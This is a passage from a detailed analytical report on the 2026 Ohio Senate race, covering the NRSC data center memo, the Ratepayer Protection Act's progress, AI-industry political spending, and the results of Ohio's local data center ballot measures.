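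In April the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, had announced $79 million for Husted, nearly a quarter of the $342 million it planned to spend on eight races, according to WVXU's *If money talks, the $79M infusion into Husted's campaign says a lot* (2026). But Republicans had no one willing to defend data centers, and the companies' money could have paid for ads that did so without featuring Husted.

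The committee may instead have been preparing an excuse. It wrote twice that data centers or the companies that built them would get the blame if Husted lost. Its statement that party committees couldn't fix the problem also excused the NRSC in advance.

The timing makes it unlikely that the memo was mainly meant as an excuse for losing. The election was still eleven weeks away, and a party committee that gives up in August makes it harder to raise money for its candidate. A private memo also can't serve as an excuse unless it becomes public. A deliberate leak to Axios by someone at the NRSC would make this motive more plausible, along with that of signaling to outside groups, but a leak by an annoyed recipient or a rival Republican wouldn't support either one much. Most likely, the committee was truly worried and wanted the companies to pay for the response, with the excuse as a side benefit.

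### How politicians responded

Husted's campaign didn't say whether it agreed with the committee. His spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, told Downs about the bill Husted introduced in July to make data centers pay for their power, and said that where to build them should be "a local decision". She added that Brown had "three decades in Congress" to act and had done nothing. Neither Husted's team nor the NRSC responded to WCPO's request for comment for *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried about Ohio's U.S. Senate*.

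Brown's campaign used the memo against Husted. His campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, told Downs that Husted was "begging his special-interest buddies and corporate friends" to rescue him. The appeal came from the NRSC, and there is no public evidence that Husted asked for it. Eisenhauer also repeated the ads' exaggeration by claiming that Husted had led the effort to bring "hundreds" of data centers to Ohio. Democrats were soon using the memo to raise money.

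In an interview with WCPO, Brown called Husted "the front guy on all these data centers" and argued that Husted could have put safeguards in place while he helped run the state. This was a better criticism than the count of data centers because, as lieutenant governor, Husted was responsible for promoting these projects and had some influence over their terms. The memo also gave Brown agreement from the other party that the subject was hurting Husted, which his ads couldn't provide.

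Governor DeWine defended data centers without getting into the campaign's arguments. He told WCPO that they were valuable to Ohio's economy and that people who complained about them sometimes didn't realize they used them every day. That is true, but it doesn't address the complaint about who pays. People can also use data centers and still object to living near one, just as many people who use electricity would object to a power plant next door.

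Trump offered a similar defense on the day the memo became public. He said at a cryptocurrency event at the White House that data centers could use "a little public relations help", but that a mayor or governor should want one for the jobs and taxes. Like the committee, he saw the problem as one of presentation. Later that month he told reporters that it was "OK with me" if a Republican opposed data centers.

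Other Republicans preferred to let candidates decide for themselves. One party strategist told the Washington Examiner that the issue was too local for a party committee to give "blanket guidance". Mark Weaver, a Republican strategist in Ohio, thought candidates should talk about competition with China while insisting on protections for neighbors and taxpayers, much as the NRSC had suggested. Jim Manley, a Democratic strategist, sarcastically encouraged Republicans to "lean in" on national security, evidently doubting that the argument would persuade a voter worried about an electricity bill.

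Hochul called the NRSC's request "tone deaf" and "wildly inappropriate". She told Axios that it wasn't the Senate's role to tell companies how to market their products. Her objection is weaker because the NRSC is a campaign organization, not part of the Senate. Political parties often advise friendly industries, though rarely so bluntly.

### How the industry responded

Neither the Data Center Coalition nor any AI company is known to have replied publicly to the memo. Unnamed industry officials told Axios that companies would win the argument locally, with job training, community funds and promises to cover the cost of the power, water and infrastructure they used. In this they disagreed with the committee, which wanted opinion to change across Ohio in less than three months.

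AI chief executives were more worried in private. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted an Axios report that they were in "full panic mode" and couldn't find a message that would change minds quickly enough. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, wrote on X in response to the memo that the situation was "a powder keg" and that the AI industry had "failed miserably in doing the basics" of selling itself.

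Pollster Adam Carlson doubted that a publicity campaign would help by then, arguing that companies should have tried to win people over before local opposition formed. Ohio's experience supports him. In places such as American Township and Adams County, residents learned about a project only after its developer had the land, and an advertisement about community benefits wouldn't have undone the resentment this caused.

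### Advertising and promises in Ohio

The clearest industry effort in Ohio after the memo came from Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, the AI industry's best-known super PAC. On 31 August, the nonprofit announced a pro-data-center campaign that would begin in Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions on advertising, local organizing, research and public education, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

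The announcement came 13 days after the memo's date, but the memo may not have prompted it. Tech companies were already "scrambling" to prepare media campaigns when Isenstadt wrote about the memo, and a campaign in three states takes time to plan. Build American AI also said it was focusing for now on the issue rather than particular races. It expected to expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027.

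That choice makes sense for the companies. Ohio's legislature had a pending data center bill that could limit their tax breaks, while a US senator had no vote on those breaks. The group's message was also more conciliatory than the memo. The group praised Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, for making companies pay for what they consume, even though Abbott had paused new grid approvals for data centers until the state audited them.

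It isn't clear how much Build American AI spent in Ohio, because advertising that never mentions a candidate mostly doesn't appear in federal election filings. Nonprofits of its kind also generally don't have to name their donors. Even if the group had spent its entire $50 million in Ohio, that would have been less than a tenth of the more than $500 million in advertising on the Senate race. If it had split the money evenly among the three states, about $17 million would have gone to Ohio.

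Its sponsors also set up a super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who shared their views and oppose those who didn't. There is no sign that it played a significant part in Husted's race.

Most of the industry's known promises to Ohio communities came before the memo. EdgeConneX had made its offer to Ashville in the spring, and OpenAI and SB Energy made their promises to Pike County on 17 August, the day before the memo. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon had already signed Trump's pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers needed. These promises may have helped in particular towns, but data centers remained an issue in the Senate race. In September, The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026) reported that debate over the Pike County project had come to dominate the campaign.

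### AI money and the Senate race

AI companies and their investors had enough money to make a difference in Ohio. Signal Ohio reported in August that Leading the Future had raised $75 million for federal elections, while Gizmodo put its total at $140 million or more. The larger figure may include money for state races or for affiliated groups. Terpstra (2026) reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that AI interest groups had put tens of millions of dollars into elections around the country by the end of September.

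Little of this appears to have gone to Husted. Reporters did not identify Leading the Future as a major spender in the race. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had given $40 million to a nonprofit called Public First Action, and super PACs it backed spent heavily in Ohio. But they spent in a House race, between the Republican Max Miller and the Democrat Brian Poindexter, according to *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really* (Houghtaling, 2026).

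One group concerned with AI policy did advertise against Husted in the Senate race. In late October, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic political action committee that favors regulating AI, announced $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Even the whole amount would have been only about half a percent of the advertising in Ohio, and it came less than two weeks before election day.

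The large sums from the technology industry came from cryptocurrency. Fairshake's $55 million made up roughly a quarter of the outside spending on Husted's side, but its backers had no obvious reason to spend it on improving the reputation of data centers.

AI companies also had a good reason to avoid being associated with Husted. Brown had asked in his first ad who Husted was really working for, and a lot of advertising paid for by AI companies would have suggested that he was working for them. Davis-Diver thought the cryptocurrency money might likewise hurt Husted more than it helped. The companies could have tried to make data centers more popular without mentioning him, as the NRSC had asked, but they had little time and no message they trusted.

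## Husted's defense, March to October 2026

Husted began talking about the cost of data centers four months before Brown's first ad. He kept defending data centers as necessary but increasingly said that the companies behind them should pay their own way.

### The White House pledge

On 4 March 2026 Husted joined Trump at the White House, where Elon Musk and executives from other AI companies promised to cover their data centers' electricity costs. Trump had announced this Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address eight days earlier. Seven companies accepted it. They agreed to build, bring or buy new power sources and to pay for the equipment that delivers the power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states,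 and to pay those rates even for electricity they didn't use.

Accounts differ on what Trump signed. Husted's campaign spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, told Signal Ohio in July that it was an executive order requiring companies to fund their own power and return excess electricity to the grid. A photo caption in the Associated Press's *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) describes Trump as signing the pledge itself, and Husted's Senate office later gave the same account. The official document, the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), is a proclamation. It has the same name as the pledge, so all these accounts may describe the same document, but it wasn't an executive order.

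An executive order normally directs federal officials to do something, but this proclamation gives no one any instructions. Trump declared the pledge national policy and noted that seven companies had accepted it, but he set no penalty for breaking it. The proclamation also doesn't mention returning excess electricity. The closest it comes is a promise that companies will coordinate with grid operators to make the grid more reliable.

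Husted also made the pledge sound stronger than it was. In his office's *Husted attends roundtable with president on lowering energy costs* (2026), he praised "requiring companies to fund their own power," although the companies had volunteered to do so. He mainly argued that the United States needed to lead in AI to stay ahead of China. He acknowledged that Ohio families were worried about their bills.

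By mid-September, more than 300 utilities, electric cooperatives, technology companies and others had signed the pledge, and several governors, including DeWine, had endorsed it. This broad support made the pledge a safe position for Husted, but backing it did little to set him apart from Brown, who also wanted data centers to pay for their power.

The March event shows that Husted wasn't simply reacting to Brown's ads. In early June, a month before Brown's first ad, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Husted had recently expressed concern about data centers' electricity use and wanted them to offset it. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by MPR News, 77 percent of Americans were concerned that data centers would raise electricity costs.

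### The July bill

Husted introduced a bill on the subject, the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate on 16 July. Sivaraman dates this to one day after Brown's ad, but Brown's first ad had started running the week before, so Sivaraman must mean a later one. Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida had sponsored a companion bill that was already moving through the House.

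The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, a federal law that lists standards state regulators must consider but may reject. Under the U.S. Senate text, the new standard would cover sites that mainly run computing and data storage equipment and have a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, counting all the buildings on one campus together. AEP Ohio's special tariff, by comparison, starts at 25 megawatts.

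The standard would cover only customers who requested or signed an electricity contract after the bill became law. Most of the data centers Brown was attacking Husted over already had contracts, so the standard wouldn't have applied to them unless they signed new ones.

A covered data center would have to pay the full added cost of any power plant, transmission line or local equipment that its utility needed to serve it. It would still owe that money if it canceled its contract or stopped buying electricity. The utility would also have to get a financial guarantee or a contribution from the company before starting the work. These terms would strongly protect other customers from having to pay for that work if a developer abandoned its project.

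But no state would have to adopt the standard. State regulators would have a year to start considering it and two years to decide whether to adopt it. Utilities whose rates the state doesn't set, such as many city-owned ones, would decide for themselves. The bill gives no federal agency the power to impose the standard.

A state could also skip the process for any utility for which it had already considered or adopted a comparable standard. Ohio's utilities commission could plausibly claim this exemption for AEP Ohio, whose tariff it approved in 2025. The bill would therefore have mattered more to customers of Ohio's other utilities.

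The bill doesn't require data centers to build power plants and doesn't mention returning power to the grid. In August, a WVXU article said the bill required companies to return excess electricity and quoted Natoce calling it "a commonsense solution". Natoce had described the supposed executive order in nearly the same way in July, also incorrectly.

An even larger gap in Husted's standard concerns PJM's capacity prices, which data centers help raise for everyone in the region. Even if Ohio had adopted the standard in full, it would have left that increase mostly untouched, because the increase isn't the cost of an upgrade that a utility makes for one customer.

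Joshua Basseches, an energy policy professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Sivaraman that the federal government had never legislated in this area. He expected many legal challenges and disputes over authority if the bill became law, but was encouraged that politicians of both parties agreed on the goal.

Google and Microsoft, two of the companies that might have to pay, supported the bill, according to *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026). Both had already signed Trump's pledge, so they may have expected to bear these costs anyway. A standard that states could reject also posed little danger to them.

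An earlier draft of the House version could have applied to other large users of electricity, but the committee narrowed it in July to cover only data centers. The committee then approved the bill 52 to 0, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). In the Senate, Mike Lee, the Utah Republican who chaired the energy committee, had said in June that data center legislation wasn't currently a priority for him.

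Husted's bill addressed who should pay for new power, but not how to produce it more cheaply. Since 2023 he had favored fossil fuels and nuclear for data centers, and he called wind and solar "inadequate" for the new demand. Victor Flatt, an environmental law professor at Case Western, told Sivaraman that solar panels with batteries were the cheapest and fastest option in most places, but that Ohio and the federal government had put up obstacles. If Flatt is right, Husted was asking companies to pay for new power while opposing one way to make it cheaper.

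### Husted turns against the tax break

On 22 July Husted tried a different argument on a conservative podcast, saying that anyone "connected to a wire" was using a data center and that "when we look in the mirror, we are the problem". People's use of online services does create demand for data centers, but telling voters that they are the problem is a poor answer to complaints about their electricity bills, especially when the state has given the companies a tax break.

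He was much harder on the companies in an interview with the Statehouse News Bureau later that month, saying that they had done "a terrible job" of explaining the value of data centers and that "they've earned that backlash" (WYSU). He also said that Ohio should stop awarding the sales tax exemption, which he had once strongly supported.

Husted mostly criticized how companies communicated. He complained that they hadn't been open about the benefits of data centers, such as local jobs, construction work and lower property taxes. The NRSC made much the same complaint about three weeks later. But Husted also said the companies hadn't offered to pay the energy bills of communities near the power plants they built. This request for money went further than his own legislation, under which a data center would pay only for what it needed.

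Husted did change his position on the tax break, but he gave up little by doing so. DeWine had already paused new awards, Brown had called for an end to the exemption, and Husted had no vote on state taxes. He also didn't propose changing the long contracts with Amazon, Meta and Google.

In the same interview, Husted said the federal government had little business regulating data centers. He thought the state had a somewhat larger role, but that local governments and residents should decide whether to accept them. His federal bill, introduced within weeks of the interview, was consistent with this view because it left the decision to the states. Democrats later attacked the bill for deferring to the states.

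Ohio's largest data center project doesn't fit Husted's view that such projects are a local matter. The Times Leader described the project's Pike County site as federal land and listed the US Department of Energy as a partner. A national trade deal was also funding much of the project's gas power. County commissioners therefore had limited influence over whether the campus would be built.

### "It's not really a shift"

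Husted denied that he had changed his position. "It's not really a shift," he told Spectrum News in remarks that MPR News reported in early September. He pointed to the property taxes he said he had made companies pay and to his efforts to make them hire locally.

As lieutenant governor, Husted supported the tax break for data centers, the main incentive Ohio had used to attract them, and presented the centers as a tremendous opportunity for Ohioans (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). But by late July 2026 he wanted the state to stop offering it.

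His point about property taxes is slightly stronger. Sivaraman found that Husted had consistently argued that data centers broaden the tax base of rural communities. But he gave this as a reason to welcome the companies, and local governments often waived most of the tax.

His demand that companies pay for grid upgrades also seems to have been new in 2026. The earlier statements Sivaraman collected were about investment and Ohio's reputation as a technology hub. But electricity demand was growing slowly when he became lieutenant governor, and PJM's capacity price didn't jump until after he had left for the Senate. A politician could reasonably change his view once costs had risen, and Husted would have had a better defense if he had said so.

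Husted still believed that Ohio needed data centers. In September 2026 he told the Senate that they supported "almost every aspect of modern life". But he had changed his mind about the terms on which Ohio should accept them.

### What he advertised instead

The campaign called Brown a hypocrite because he had praised Amazon in 2015, but the charge drew attention to the subject Brown wanted to talk about.

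Husted chose another subject for his own advertising. An August ad called his opponent "Senator" Sherrod Brown and told viewers "he's been there for 32 years", meaning in Washington. Signal Ohio pointed out that this could lead a casual viewer to think Brown was the incumbent, which many Ohioans already believed. Brown had served 32 years in Congress but had been out of office since January 2025. The confusion was useful to Husted because voters angry about their electricity bills might blame the man they thought was their senator.

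In early September, about eight weeks after Brown's first data center ad, Husted still wasn't airing any of his own on the subject. It is less clear whether he answered Brown on television in the last two months of the campaign.

Republicans elsewhere did address the issue. From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent over $22 million on ads that mentioned data centers and supported Republican candidates, slightly more than they spent on such ads for Democrats, according to the NPR analysis that MPR News published. More than half of the Republican money was spent in Georgia, where some of the ads attacked another Republican, Burt Jones, in the primary for governor. In Florida, a group supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, paid over $2.5 million for an ad in which he promised to fight for a "ratepayer protection plan".

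Husted was sponsoring a bill with almost the same name, so he had the material for a similar ad. He may have avoided the subject because of his record. Donalds could present himself as a check on the industry, but if Husted had run an ad doing the same, Brown's supporters could have responded by replaying Husted's old announcements. Jones's defeat in Georgia was also a warning that such attack ads could hurt a Republican with ties to the industry, although data centers were only part of the case against him.

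David Cohen, director of the Bliss Institute of Applied Politics at the University of Akron, doubted that any defense would work. He told WVXU in August that the issue was "like getting sprayed by a skunk", and that the smell would linger through November however hard Husted scrubbed. Cohen gave no polling to support this prediction, but there was good reason to believe it. Husted's record consisted of public events and press releases, so he could not erase it by changing his position, and each change he made in 2026 came close to admitting that Brown had a point.

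Husted's campaign dismissed the idea that data centers would decide the race. It had reason to say this whether or not it was true, since agreeing with the NRSC's memo would have helped Brown. Husted's two attempts in September to get his bill through the Senate before the election suggest that he took the issue seriously.

### The Senate blocks the bill

The House passed its version on 16 September by 417 votes to 3. The next day Husted asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected, as Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports.

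Husted argued that the bill would help the industry as well as households. He said that if Americans thought every new data center would raise their bills, communities would reject them, construction would slow and China would gain ground. His response to the backlash was more practical than the NRSC's request for better publicity because he accepted that people had a reason to worry about costs.

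Heinrich thought it wasn't enough to tell states to consider making data centers pay. He asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead. It would have forced the largest users of electricity to finance the grid equipment they needed and given them reliable transmission service in exchange. He also wanted Congress to do more about water use, clean energy and developers' dealings with local communities. Bernie Moreno, Husted's fellow Ohio Republican, objected to Heinrich's request and accused him of "Democrat obstruction".

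Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, brought the House bill back on 30 September, in what Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) described as the final votes before the midterms. Senators voted 57 to 43 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes required. Four Democrats voted in favor: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. The other 53 votes must have come from the Senate's 53 Republicans. Georgia had accounted for about 30 percent of the country's spending on data center ads, which may help explain why both of its senators broke with their party.

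Husted told the Senate that the bill was "the only path" available that day to lower electricity prices and that "no other options remain", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Both claims were exaggerated. States would have had two years to decide, and the standard was for new data centers, so at best the bill would have prevented some future increases. Heinrich's bill had also been an option until Moreno blocked it 13 days earlier.

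Thune accused Democrats of wanting to deny Republicans a win in an election year. Nearly every House Democrat had voted for the bill, which gives his accusation some support. Senate Democrats also had an obvious interest in denying Husted a success five weeks before the election. But the criticism that the bill was too weak wasn't new. In July, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, had called the House's bills "a good start" but complained that they didn't make data center owners pay fully for the demand they created.

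Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their costs. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026) reported that Democrats blocked it because it didn't go far enough. Schumer's description was accurate, but a weak law is usually better than none unless it makes a stronger one less likely. Democrats could reasonably fear that this one would, because Republicans could have claimed they had dealt with the problem. A mandatory law would also have been harder to put into practice than Schumer suggested, since states regulate most utilities' retail rates and some would probably have gone to court.

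After the vote, Husted could blame others, but his efforts had not produced a law. Brown wasn't in the Senate, so he hadn't had to vote on either party's bill. Senators then went home to campaign, and Roll Call ranked Husted as the most vulnerable senator seeking reelection. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

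## The vote of 3 November 2026

Brown beat Husted by 250,273 votes, or 5.3 percentage points. On the same day, voters in 18 Ohio communities decided 21 local measures on data centers, and the industry lost every one.

### The Senate count

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sherrod Brown (Democrat) | 2,354,302 | 50.2% |
| Jon Husted (Republican) | 2,104,029 | 44.9% |
| Bill Redpath (Libertarian) | 130,892 | 2.8% |
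| Greg Levy (independent) | 96,506 | 2.1% |

Redpath and Levy together took almost 5 percent, nearly as much as the gap between Brown and Husted. Brown won a majority, so he would have beaten Husted even if every Redpath and Levy voter had chosen Husted.

The race looked much closer on election night. The Associated Press called it for Brown at 11:12 p.m. with 87 percent of the vote reported (Payne, 2026, *Democrat Sherrod Brown to return to US Senate*). At that point Brown had 48.6 percent and Husted 46.5 (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026, *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*). If the 87 percent estimate was right, Brown must have won the remaining ballots by about 27 points. Large, heavily Democratic cities probably cast many of them. Articles written that night still give his lead as about two points, which is less than half the final margin. The last polling averages also understated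 his margin, putting him ahead by two to three points.

Secretary of State Frank LaRose certified the statewide results on 4 December. Ohioans cast a record 4.7 million ballots, a turnout of 59.2 percent of registered voters, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026). This must be a midterm record, since about 5.7 million people voted in Brown's 2024 race. County audits continued after certification, and LaRose can still amend the totals. A recount in Lucas County, which includes Toledo, had already turned up more than 2,500 missing votes, equal to about 1 percent of Brown's margin, and reversed the result of a state House race.

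Payne noted that Brown is the seventh senator since 1946 to lose reelection and later win a seat again. The last before him was Slade Gorton, a Washington Republican, in 1988.

### Where Brown gained

Brown lost to Bernie Moreno by 3.6 points in 2024, so the margin moved about nine points in his favor in two years. About a million fewer people voted than in 2024, a presidential year. Brown's total fell by almost 297,000 votes, or 11 percent, while Husted received 753,000 fewer votes than Moreno had, a drop of 26 percent. The totals can't show how many of Moreno's voters stayed home and how many switched to Brown.

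Brown won seven counties that he had lost in 2024, and they don't have much in common:

- Delaware County, north of Columbus, and Lake County, east of Cleveland, are largely suburban.
- Mahoning and Trumbull counties, around Youngstown and Warren, are old steel and manufacturing areas that used to vote reliably for Democrats.
- Portage and Wood counties each have a large state university.
- Erie County, on the lake, includes the small city of Sandusky.

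Delaware County is the most surprising of these, because no Democrat had carried it in a Senate election since 1986. Brown was also the first Democratic Senate candidate since 1980 to pass 60 percent in Hamilton County, home of Cincinnati.

The Vindicator column *Mahoning, Trumbull deliver for Democrats* (2026) called those two counties pivotal to the party's statewide wins. They are a useful indicator, since Brown's wins and losses in both have matched his statewide results. But he would have won without them, because his statewide lead was far larger than any margin two midsize counties could have added.

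Brown carried eight of Ohio's 15 congressional districts and came within about a point of winning the 8th, in the southwest, where voters reelected a Republican congressman. Rural Ohio remained strongly Republican. He got 34 percent in the 4th district and 36 percent in the 2nd, and in CNN's exit poll he lost rural voters by 25 points while winning suburban ones by 17. His gains changed the result in suburbs, college towns and old industrial cities, but not in most of the farm counties where developers had been buying land.

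Democrat Amy Acton did better than Brown, winning the governor's race by nearly eight points, according to *2026 election in Ohio delivered close races, surprise endings and historic results* (Kasler, 2026).

Brown didn't mention data centers in *Thank you, Ohio!* (2026), the message he sent supporters within minutes of the Associated Press calling the race for him. He wrote that the campaign had taken on "Big Tech", but he listed it alongside insurance companies, drug companies and Wall Street, and also mentioned corruption, war and outside spending against him. The message was a thank-you note to donors, not an analysis of the vote. But after four months of calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", Brown treated the issue as part of a broader complaint about corporations and billionaires.

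### The local measures

The 21 measures fall into five groups, going by the list that Rogelberg compiled.

| Type of measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or strict limit on data centers | 13 | Conneaut, Defiance, Granville, Grove City, Hubbard, Monroeville, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton, Upper Sandusky, Urbana |
| Referendum on rezoning land | 4 | Wilmington |
| New township zoning | 2 | Monroe Township, Sprigg Township |
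| Referendum on a single project | 1 | Ashville |
| Conditions on local tax breaks | 1 | Perry |

Wilmington voted on four measures and every other community on one, so some reports count 21 measures and others 18 communities. The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026) counted only communities with bans on the ballot, which excludes Wilmington, Perry, Ashville and the townships. Its total of 10 is still three short of the 13 in the table, so the newspaper probably defined a ban more narrowly.

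Ohio had about half of the country's data center measures that day. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, put the national total at 41. A website that tracks such measures counted 47, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). The only community known to have sided with a data center was Harwood, North Dakota, which has 940 residents.

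Measures like these usually reach the ballot because residents are angry enough, often about a particular project, to collect signatures. The 18 communities were therefore not a random sample of Ohio, and the industry was always likely to lose most of the votes. The margins are more informative than the number of defeats, because a petition needs only a small minority of voters, but between two-thirds and seven-eighths of voters took the residents' side in the places with published results.

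### Bans and size limits

Trenton passed its ban on data centers above 25 megawatts by 80 percent to 20. The VW Independent reported that nine communities, including Trenton, approved measures modeled on the proposed constitutional amendment.

Other cities banned data centers of any size. Trapnell puts Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana in this group. That would leave at most eight of the 13 for the 25-megawatt model, one fewer than the other count, so reporters evidently classified at least one measure differently. The difference between a total ban and the 25-megawatt model matters mainly to a hospital or telephone company that wants a separate building for its own servers. A total ban might prevent that, depending on how the city defines a data center.

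In Piqua, north of Dayton, voters approved the ban by about two to one. They also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data center in November 2025. The recalls aren't among the 21 measures, but they may worry local officials elsewhere more than any of the bans, because they show that officials who approve a data center could lose their seats before the next regular election.

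Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people in northwest Ohio, voted nearly 77 percent in favor of its ban. In June, Smartland Energy had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant on 46 acres there, which would sell power directly to a data center on 100 acres next door. Smartland said it wouldn't build, own or run the data center, and it hadn't chosen a customer.

The petition's organizers included Angela Huffman, a sixth-generation farmer who lives about 10 miles from the site and leads Farm Action, a group critical of corporate power in agriculture. She said that people "already knew about the issue" and that the hard part was reaching them in time. She objected to the tax breaks and the lack of local say, not to AI or development in general, and thought fairer terms from the start would have reduced opposition. After the vote, Smartland said it respected the outcome and would take time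 to reflect, which The VW Independent read as an apparent admission that the project had no future in the city.

### Wilmington, Ashville and Perry

Wilmington, the seat of Clinton County in southwest Ohio, had rezoned four rural residential sites for light industry to make room for a data center. Each rezoning went to a separate referendum, and about 80 percent of voters rejected all four. The vote blocks the rezoning this project needed but doesn't ban data centers in Wilmington. The developer would have to win a new zoning decision or find other land.

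Ashville held a referendum on the deal its village council had made with EdgeConneX in April. The county board of elections had voted unanimously to put it on the ballot, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). Residents rejected the deal, although Rogelberg reported that the campus was already under construction.

The vote's legal effect in Ashville is hard to predict. Without the deal's exemption, the village's moratorium should apply to EdgeConneX again until it expires, but the company could argue that the moratorium doesn't cover work already permitted. The village may also lose the $102 million the company had offered.

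Perry, a village in Lake County, had the mildest measure, which passed with more than 87 percent of the vote, the largest majority among the published results. It allows data centers, but a developer that wants a local tax break must first accept noise limits and provide a bond that the village can claim if the data center doesn't produce the promised tax revenue. The bond addresses a weakness of many of Ohio's earlier agreements, in which communities gave up revenue at the start in return for benefits that might not arrive. However, a developer willing to pay full taxes could apparently avoid these conditions.

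### What the measures can stop

A ban works best against a project that hasn't started. Organizers in Trenton hoped their ban would keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but Rogelberg reported that it probably wouldn't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. Sunbury, north of Columbus, aimed its ban at another possible Amazon project, whose fate was still unclear after the vote.

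Sprigg Township's new zoning is meant to protect farmland from large data centers, but it may come too late for the Adams County site, where work began in March. If so, the residents who began the campaign for a statewide ban will be able to refuse future data centers, but not the one they organized against.

City bans also apply only within city limits. A developer shut out of Upper Sandusky can look for land in a neighboring township, perhaps one with no zoning. A local vote can't overrule the Ohio Power Siting Board on a gas plant.

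Within those limits, some of the bans will be difficult to undo. Sunbury, Pataskala and Upper Sandusky put theirs in their city charters, so a future council that wanted the tax revenue from data centers couldn't lift the ban without another public vote.

Courts could still strike the bans down. The rulings on Trentonand Ashville before the election decided only whether residents could vote, which leaves open whether a city may prohibit an entire industry. Public approval gives a city more political reason to defend a ban than Lordstown's council had in 2025, but the city would still have to cover its legal costs.

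### Who campaigned

Volunteers did much of the work for the restrictions, as they had for Conserve Ohio's statewide petition for a constitutional amendment. Another group, Data Center Resistance, filed court papers supporting the Trenton residents. Local ballot committees report their finances to county boards of elections, so there is no statewide total for either side.

Build American AI advertised in favor of data centers in general, so its spending can't be matched to particular local votes. If its advertising reached these towns, it didn't win the vote in any of them. The Data Center Coalition didn't respond when the *Ohio Capital Journal* asked about the results.

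The opponents also won in places where Brown had lost heavily. In 2024 he lost Clinton County, which includes Wilmington, by 45.5 points and Wyandot County, which includes Upper Sandusky, by 42.7, according to Akashic's *Ohio 2024 Senate Election*, a compilation of official returns. A city can be less Republican than the county around it, but majorities of 77 and 80 percent there must have included many Republicans.

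Conserve Ohio now has to collect more signatures because so many people voted. A constitutional amendment in Ohio needs signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. That was about 413,000 in 2026, and it will be close to 470,000 after an election with 4.7 million ballots. Kasler (2026) described the record turnout as a challenge for the group's plan to reach the 2027 ballot in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*.

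## How far data centers explain Brown's victory

In its memo, the NRSC blamed data centers more than anything else for Husted's trouble. If it was right, Husted should have lost ground after Brown began running ads about data centers in July, and he should have done worse than a Republican who didn't share his record. Public polls and the results show little sign of either. The issue probably helped Brown, but by less than his final margin.

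### Polls before and after the ads

Husted's lead had disappeared before Brown ran an ad about data centers. Emerson College had Husted six points ahead in August 2025, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Poll Shows Husted Leading Brown by Six* (2025). His lead was three points four months later in Emerson College Polling's *Trump Approval Underwater Among Ohio Voters* (2025), and still three in April 2026 in *Survey of 1000 Ohio Registered Voters, April 2026 Toplines* by Alexander, Miller and colleagues (2026). By the start of June, Brown led by eight in Fox News' *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026). Later that month he led by three in a poll by AARP (2026), an advocacy group for older Americans.

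Fox polled again about a month after the ads began. Blanton (2026), in *Economic anxiety and candidate concerns define Ohio Senate race*, reported on 13 August that Brown led by eight points and that 40 percent of voters called inflation their top issue. The Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown leads Jon Husted in Ohio Senate poll* noted that both candidates had the same support as in June, 53 percent to 45.

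Most autumn polls surveyed likely voters and had Brown ahead by smaller margins. He led by six points in a CNN poll reported in Political Wire's *Sherrod Brown Leads in Ohio Senate Race* (2026), five in Fox News' *Gender gap and pocketbook pain shape Ohio Senate race* (2026) and four in Marist Poll's *Midterm Elections in Ohio, October 2026* (2026). A Suffolk University poll reported in Political Wire's *Democrats Hold Leads in Ohio* (2026) had him up by three, and *Ohio General Election 2026* (2026), a survey from the last week of the campaign, had him up by two.

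| Poll | Sample and margin of error | Senate lead | Governor lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson, August 2025 | – | Husted 6 | Ramaswamy 10 |
| Emerson, December 2025 | – | Husted 3 | Acton 1 |
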